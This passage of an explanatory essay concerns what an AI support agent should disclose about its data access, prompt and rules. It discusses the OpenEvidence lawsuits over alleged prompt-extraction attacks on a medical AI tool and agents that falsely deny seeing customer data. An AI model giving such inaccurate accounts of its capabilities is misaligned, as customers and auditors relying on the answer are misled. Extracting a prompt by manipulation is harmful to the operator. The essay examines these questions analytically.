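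The denial does little for security. Anyone who has used a support agent to trace a parcel knows that it can see where the parcel is going, and a fraudster will work that out too. But a customer may rely on the answer. Someone hiding from a former partner might ask because they want to know who can see their new address. An auditor who believed the answer would record that the agent handles no personal data, and might leave out the most important checks.

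A refusal would be better, but it would still leave the customer's reasonable question unanswered. The shop loses nothing if the agent explains that it can look up a customer's own orders, including the delivery address, once the customer has logged in. The explanation doesn't give an attacker a password or a way around the login.

The false answer may not be a lie, since the model may have no customer record in its context yet. An auditor with access to the system can tell the possible causes apart by comparing the agent's answer with its tool list, its credentials and the logs, before and after an order look-up.

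| What the auditor finds | Likely cause | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| A denial before the look-up and a correct answer afterwards | The model had no record in its context | Add a sentence to the prompt about what the agent can look up |
| A denial even with a record in the context, and no instruction to deny it | Habits from training | Add the same sentence and test again |
| An instruction in the prompt to deny access | The shop's own decision | Replace it with a short true answer |

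The auditor should ask each question several times, since a model's answers vary. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a newer one may respond differently.

### The trade-secret claim

A company may also keep its prompt secret for commercial rather than security reasons, to hide it from competitors. At least one company has tried to get American courts to enforce this secrecy.

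In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool for medical professionals, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that a Pathway co-founder had repeatedly tried to trick the tool into revealing its system prompt. It also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The lawyers and law professors Bloomberg Law consulted found the trade-secret claim the most interesting, though the suit also included claims of computer fraud and breach of contract.

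American federal law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means. A system prompt that a model recites on request may not meet these conditions. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* summarises Pathway's argument that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Pathway Medical (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify any trade secret, and that the federal computer-fraud law doesn't apply to public websites.

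On the other side, Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe a parallel with ordinary software. A company can sell a program to the public and still protect the source code as a trade secret, because buyers get only a compiled version that is hard to read. The parallel only partly supports OpenEvidence, because recovering readable code from a compiled program takes skill and time, while people can often extract prompts with little effort. OpenEvidence's allegation about stolen credentials seems stronger, since access through a false identity could be improper even if the model answered readily.

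The court never decided the question in the Pathway case. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway in 2025, and that October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence can bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue them in the Doximity case. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss that case in September, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts "to stifle fair competition" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, and by early November 2025 only the Doximity case remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

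Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt Injection, Model Extraction* says that patents tend to suit inventions that competitors can reverse engineer, while trade-secret protection suits the more obscure parts of a system. It cites the OpenEvidence disputes as a sign that parts of AI models may be more accessible than developers assume. Keeping commercially valuable information in a prompt is therefore risky.

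An operator can follow OWASP and assume that its prompt will leak without undermining a later trade-secret claim. It can forbid extraction in its terms of use and restrict who sees the prompt, while building its software so that a leak does no serious damage. Publishing the prompt, however, would give up the trade secret for good.

### Who needs to know what

Much of the dispute disappears once the shop stops looking for a single level of disclosure that suits everyone.

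| Audience | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That the agent is an AI, what it helps with, the main refund rules and how to reach a person | The prompt's wording and the tools' parameters |
| A logged-in customer | Their own orders, what data the agent can look up about them, and what to do after a refusal | Other customers' records and the details of fraud checks |
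| A partner's agent | The skills on offer, accepted formats, how to log in, rate limits and why a request failed | Internal addresses and anything about other partners |
| An auditor | The prompt, tool definitions, permissions, the code that checks refunds, and logs | Working passwords and keys |

The public needs enough information to decide whether to use the agent. The shop could reasonably publish the £100 limit, so that a customer with a £140 claim knows to go straight to a member of staff. A fraudster could read the limit too, but knowing it would not help them exceed it, because a program enforces it.

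The law requires much less than this. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. A line at the top of the chat window would be enough, and it wouldn't have to mention the agent's tools or system prompt. Article 13 requires more detail about capabilities and limitations, but only for high-risk systems, and the information is meant for the organisations that deploy them. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

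Logging in should give customers access to their own records, but it isn't a reason to tell them more about how the agent works, because fraudsters can open accounts too.

A partner's agent needs precise information because it can't call someone to clarify a vague answer. If it sends a refund request without an order number, the error should name the missing field. Access controls on the listing restrict who receives the details first, but the partner's agent may still repeat them to the partner's customers.

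The auditor needs the most information and should get it from the shop's systems rather than from the agent. The auditor can read the code, try a refund of £101 in a test system, and check what the payment credential allows without holding the credential. If the logs contain customers' messages, the shop can remove names before sharing the logs.

Neither outsiders nor the model needs working passwords or keys. The current triggers for fraud checks also shouldn't go to customers or partners, although an auditor may have to examine them to see whether they are fair to customers.

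These audiences can get different amounts of detail, but the shorter answers have to be true. The public page may leave out the refund tool's name, but it shouldn't say that the agent can't issue refunds, because the auditor's copy of the tool list would show that it can.

### Where a conflict remains

Fraud checks are the hardest case for openness. Suppose a shop's software refers a refund request to staff because the customer has made two claims in one season. The customer may have received two broken parcels, and would like to know why the shop is suspicious. If the shop explains, the customer can point out the mistake, but fraudsters learn to space out their claims. The rule is only a guess about who is dishonest, and it works less well once dishonest people know it. Better enforcement doesn't solve this, because the software already enforces the rule. The shop can reduce the conflict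 by letting the customer ask a person to review the decision, without explaining what triggered it.

Rules that only a model can apply cause a similar difficulty. A program can compare £140 with £100, but it can't easily judge whether a customer's story makes sense, so some of the defence has to stay in the prompt, where publication might weaken it. As a more serious example, the *Model Spec* mentions that detailed policies against giving out dangerous information can themselves contain some of it. The case for withholding such policies is strong, though a company can still publish a general account of what they forbid.

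Outside overseers also remain at a disadvantage. An auditor under contract can see everything but usually can't tell the public much of it, and the public can't check what the auditor was shown. If the shop published the auditor's findings without the confidential details, readers would know that somebody had tested the refund limit, but they would have to trust an auditor whom the shop had chosen and paid.
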